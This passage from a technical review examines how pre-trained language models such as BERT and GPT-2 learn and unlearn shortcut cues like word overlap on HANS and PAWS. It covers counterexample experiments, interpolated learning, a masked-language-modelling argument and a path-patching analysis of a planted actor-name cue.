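Pre-training improved performance on HANS, and larger models with more pre-training text did better still. On PAWS, pre-training made almost no difference, and every model scored far below the roughly 71% it would get by always answering "no".

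MNLI contains 727 non-entailments in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues found 261, apparently because they counted differently.) Tu and colleagues suspected that pre-trained models were learning from this small minority. They ranked MNLI's non-entailments by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with those with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell, and with 6.4% of the training data removed, most pre-trained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 examples, so most of the removed pairs had high but not complete overlap.

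In a second experiment, fine-tuning BERT on QQP together with NLI data raised its PAWS score from 36.1 to 45.9. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 QQP pairs whose questions had the same words but different meanings, the score fell to 38.2. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3. Most of the gain therefore depended on less than 0.1% of QQP's roughly 364,000 pairs.

The models also learned these counterexamples late. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping after three or four passes, as is usual, can therefore make a model look more dependent on a shortcut than it would be with longer training. PAWS seems to require more counterexamples as well as more time. Given about 12,000 training examples from each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90%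 on PAWS, whose sentences are more than twice as long.

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, question the importance of counterexamples. They took a BERT model already fine-tuned on MNLI and trained it further on 66,000 examples that a bag-of-words network had never learned or had forgotten. Accuracy on the non-entailments in HANS rose from 29.3% to 55.9%. When they left out the 782 examples with complete overlap, accuracy reached 50.3%, but the model had already trained on those examples in the first round. The result shows that other difficult examples help too, but it does not contradict Tu and colleagues.

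Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, changed the influence of counterexamples without adding or removing any. A small network first sorted the training data, and the examples it got wrong served as counterexamples. During fine-tuning, they mixed the vector of each typical example with that of a counterexample with the same label:

z = (1 − λ) z(typical) + λ z(counterexample)

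The mixing weight λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. With this mixing, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 75.6%, while its MNLI score barely changed. Mixing in the opposite direction, which diluted the counterexamples, lowered accuracy on such examples. A probe could still detect word overlap in the improved model's vectors almost as easily as before, so the model still encoded the cue but relied on it less. Some of the small network's mistakes must involve examples that are hard for other reasons, so the gain may not come from overlap counterexamples alone.

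### Before and after the first labelled examples

If pre-training produced the overlap heuristic, BERT should show it before fine-tuning. Rajaee and colleagues tested this by turning NLI into a gap-filling task. They put a mask between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities BERT gave to "yes", "maybe" and "no". The table shows how accuracy changed with the number of training examples, K.

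| K | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 45.6 | 73.2 | 34.4 |
| 32 | 46.9 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
| 512 | 61.4 | 100.0 | 0.1 |

They conclude that the bias comes from fine-tuning. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) reports a similar decline, from about 62% on HANS without fine-tuning to below 55% after fine-tuning on 512 examples.

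The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because BERT, at 42.0% on MNLI, barely connects "yes" with entailment and would show little bias even if it detected overlap perfectly. The speed of the change is more informative, since with K = 32 BERT was still poor at MNLI but already accepted nearly every overlapping hypothesis as entailed. Pre-training may have made overlap easy to detect, because copying a word from elsewhere in the passage is often a good way to predict a masked word. Testing this would require training a randomly initialized network on the same few examples.

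Balancing the training examples across levels of overlap weakened the bias but did not remove it. With K = 512, balancing raised accuracy on non-entailments from 0.1% to 15.8%.

Chance also affects the shortcuts a model takes. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared BERT models that had the same pre-training and labelled data and scored similarly on MNLI. Their accuracy on non-entailed overlap examples in HANS still ranged from 5% to 55%, so neither the pre-training nor the labelled data can explain the spread.

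### How predicting words could weaken a cue

Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, during both pre-training and fine-tuning. In *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, Chiang (2021) argues that masked pre-training can make this tendency less harmful.

Suppose a sentence consists of a cue word, X₁, and its context, X₂. The cue predicts the label Y well but not perfectly, while the context determines it completely. A network without pre-training tends to rely on the cue, because there are few cue words and a great many contexts. Masked pre-training provides another feature, the probability of the cue word given its context:

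Π = P(X₁ | X₂)

For example, a set of posts might have four equally common contexts, two hateful and two harmless. The word "gay" appears in 90% of posts with one hateful context and 70% of posts with the other, and in 30% and 10% of posts with the harmless ones. A classifier that predicts hate when the word appears, and no hate otherwise, is right 80% of the time. One that predicts hate only when the context makes the word more than 50% likely is always right, and its prediction does not depend on whether the word appears.

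Chiang proves that Π is always at least as informative about the label as the cue itself:

I(Π; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y)

Once Π is known, the word that actually appears adds no information about the context, and therefore none about the label. Chiang also proves that Π is no harder to learn from than the word itself. A linear classifier can use Π, and the classifier's error shrinks at the same rate as that of a program that counts how often cue words and labels occur together. A network biased towards simple features can therefore use Π, and it then relies more on the context because Π comes from the context.

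The proof does not guarantee that a real network will do this, or that Π determines the label. If one harmless context made the word 60% likely, the 50% rule would fail there. Chiang points out that the predictions for other words can also depend on the cue, and that a fine-tuned classifier normally receives the unmasked sentence.

The argument holds without word order, provided that the unordered context determines the label. Knowledge of co-occurrence could therefore protect a classifier from word-level cues, but it could not protect against the overlap heuristic in the same way, because word order determines the answer on HANS.

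Chiang tested the idea on detecting hate speech and on recognising names of people, places and organisations. In the hate speech training data, every hateful post mentioned an identity such as "woman" or "gay". The name recognition test used names that did not appear in the training data. Chiang pre-trained BERT-like networks on the text of each task and varied how masking treated the cue words (the identity words or the names).

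| Pre-training | False alarms on posts with identity words (%) | Score on unseen names (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 38.7 |
| Cue words sometimes masked | 25.7 | 56.5 |
| Cue words never masked | 32.5 | 53.2 |
| Cue words replaced by a placeholder | 21.7 | 56.7 |

The last three versions masked the same number of words on average. Predicting the cue words accounted for about 7 points of the roughly 21-point drop in the false alarm rate, so Chiang's mechanism seems to be real but explains only part of the benefit. It might also have contributed in Chiang and Yogatama's artificial language, where pre-training helped with changed correlations even when synonyms shared no contexts.

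The placeholder result fits the theory less well, because the network that learned nothing about identity words in pre-training produced the fewest false positives. Chiang suggests that these words contain little useful information for the task. Pre-trained knowledge of a cue word may also make the word easier to use as a shortcut, in which case the same training both helps and harms the model.

### Ease of extraction and contrary evidence

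Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) propose in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that a classifier's use of a feature depends on both how easily the classifier can extract the feature after pre-training and how many labelled examples count against the competing cue.

Minimum description length (MDL) measures how easily a feature can be extracted. It is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs, and it is low when a classifier learns the feature quickly and accurately. A low ratio of MDL(cue) / MDL(intended feature) means that the cue is much easier to extract than the intended feature.

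Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, where the misleading cue was the presence of a 2. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the cue. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which is much harder to detect than the cue (a ratio of about 0.001), the network kept relying on the cue even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. They also report significant correlations of the same kind for pre-trained language models on grammatical tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to models fine-tuned with rewards.

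This account fits the other results fairly well. More pre-training reduced the number of contradicting examples that Warstadt and colleagues' models needed, and a few hundred counterexamples helped more with the short sentences of HANS than with the harder ones of PAWS. The account may also explain why Warstadt and colleagues' models could detect grammatical features long before they preferred them. A model can reach a nearly perfect score on a feature while still needing many examples to learn it, so the feature can keep getting easier to extract after the score stops rising.

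On this account, the effect of co-occurrence knowledge also depends on the task. The knowledge should help a classifier resist a shortcut if it makes the intended feature easier to extract, but increase reliance on the shortcut if it mostly makes the cue easier to extract. In question answering, *Think Twice* (2023) found that models with more parameters and pre-training text generally relied less on misleading features, with some exceptions.

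### Tracing a cue inside a classifier

To find out where a network processes a cue, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the reviews. They inserted names into only 72 of the training reviews (0.3%), but this was enough to affect the model's predictions. Inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive test reviews reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3%, and inserting the "positive" actor's name into negative ones reduced it from 69.9% to 33.4%.

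They located the responsible components using path patching. They ran a review through the network twice, once with the planted name and once with a neutral name of the same length. They then repeated the first run, but replaced one component's output with its output from the second. If this changed the balance between "positive" and "negative", the component was carrying the cue. A few attention heads in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers had the largest direct effect, especially one in the final layer. A second round of patching showed that these heads depended mainly on the first layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

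Eshuijs and colleagues tested this path by giving the network reviews with a neutral name but inserting the activations that the planted name had produced along the path. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the reviews contained the planted name itself, so the path carries much of the cue, but not all of it. Switching off the late heads cut the average accuracy loss from misleading names from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point.

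These interventions show that the heads cause much of the shortcut behaviour, which a probe could not do. The source of the information is less certain. Drawing on earlier work, Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that the first MLP retrieves facts about the named person. If so, the shortcut uses knowledge from pre-training, but fine-tuning could also have taught the network to recognise two particular names. Comparing the same components before and after fine-tuning would help to decide between these explanations. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so a masked language model may handle cues differently.

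Fine-tuning on data that contains a shortcut can change which abilities a model uses while leaving its pre-trained abilities largely intact. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) fine-tuned networks on artificial data with a misleading cue. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the original task and lowered it on the new one. The paper describes these neurons as a thin wrapper around the earlier ability.

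### The missing test with shuffled models

The most direct way to link co-occurrence to shortcuts would be to fine-tune the natural-order, word-shuffled and word-frequency models on MNLI and test them on HANS. A brief literature search found no study that does this or tests these models on a similar challenge set for shortcuts.

The closest experiments use models with ordinary pre-training. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) estimates how much word presence and word order each contribute to a classifier's answers. For BERT on HANS, word order counted slightly against entailment, as it should, but too little to outweigh the shared words. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* trained models to reject scrambled input. These models did much better on non-entailed examples in two of the three HANS categories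 but worse on entailed overlap examples, perhaps because they had stopped using the heuristic. Both studies connect HANS errors with neglect of word order, but neither can show that the neglect comes from pre-training.

A low HANS score for the word-shuffled model could mean either that learning co-occurrence had made the model more likely to rely on the overlap cue, or that the model had never learned enough grammar to do anything else. Warstadt and colleagues' design could separate these explanations, because its control tasks first test whether a model can detect the grammatical feature. Adding contradicting examples a few at a time would then measure how strongly each kind of pre-training biases a model towards the cue. Because scores vary between BERT models that differ only by chance, each comparison would need many fine-tuning runs.
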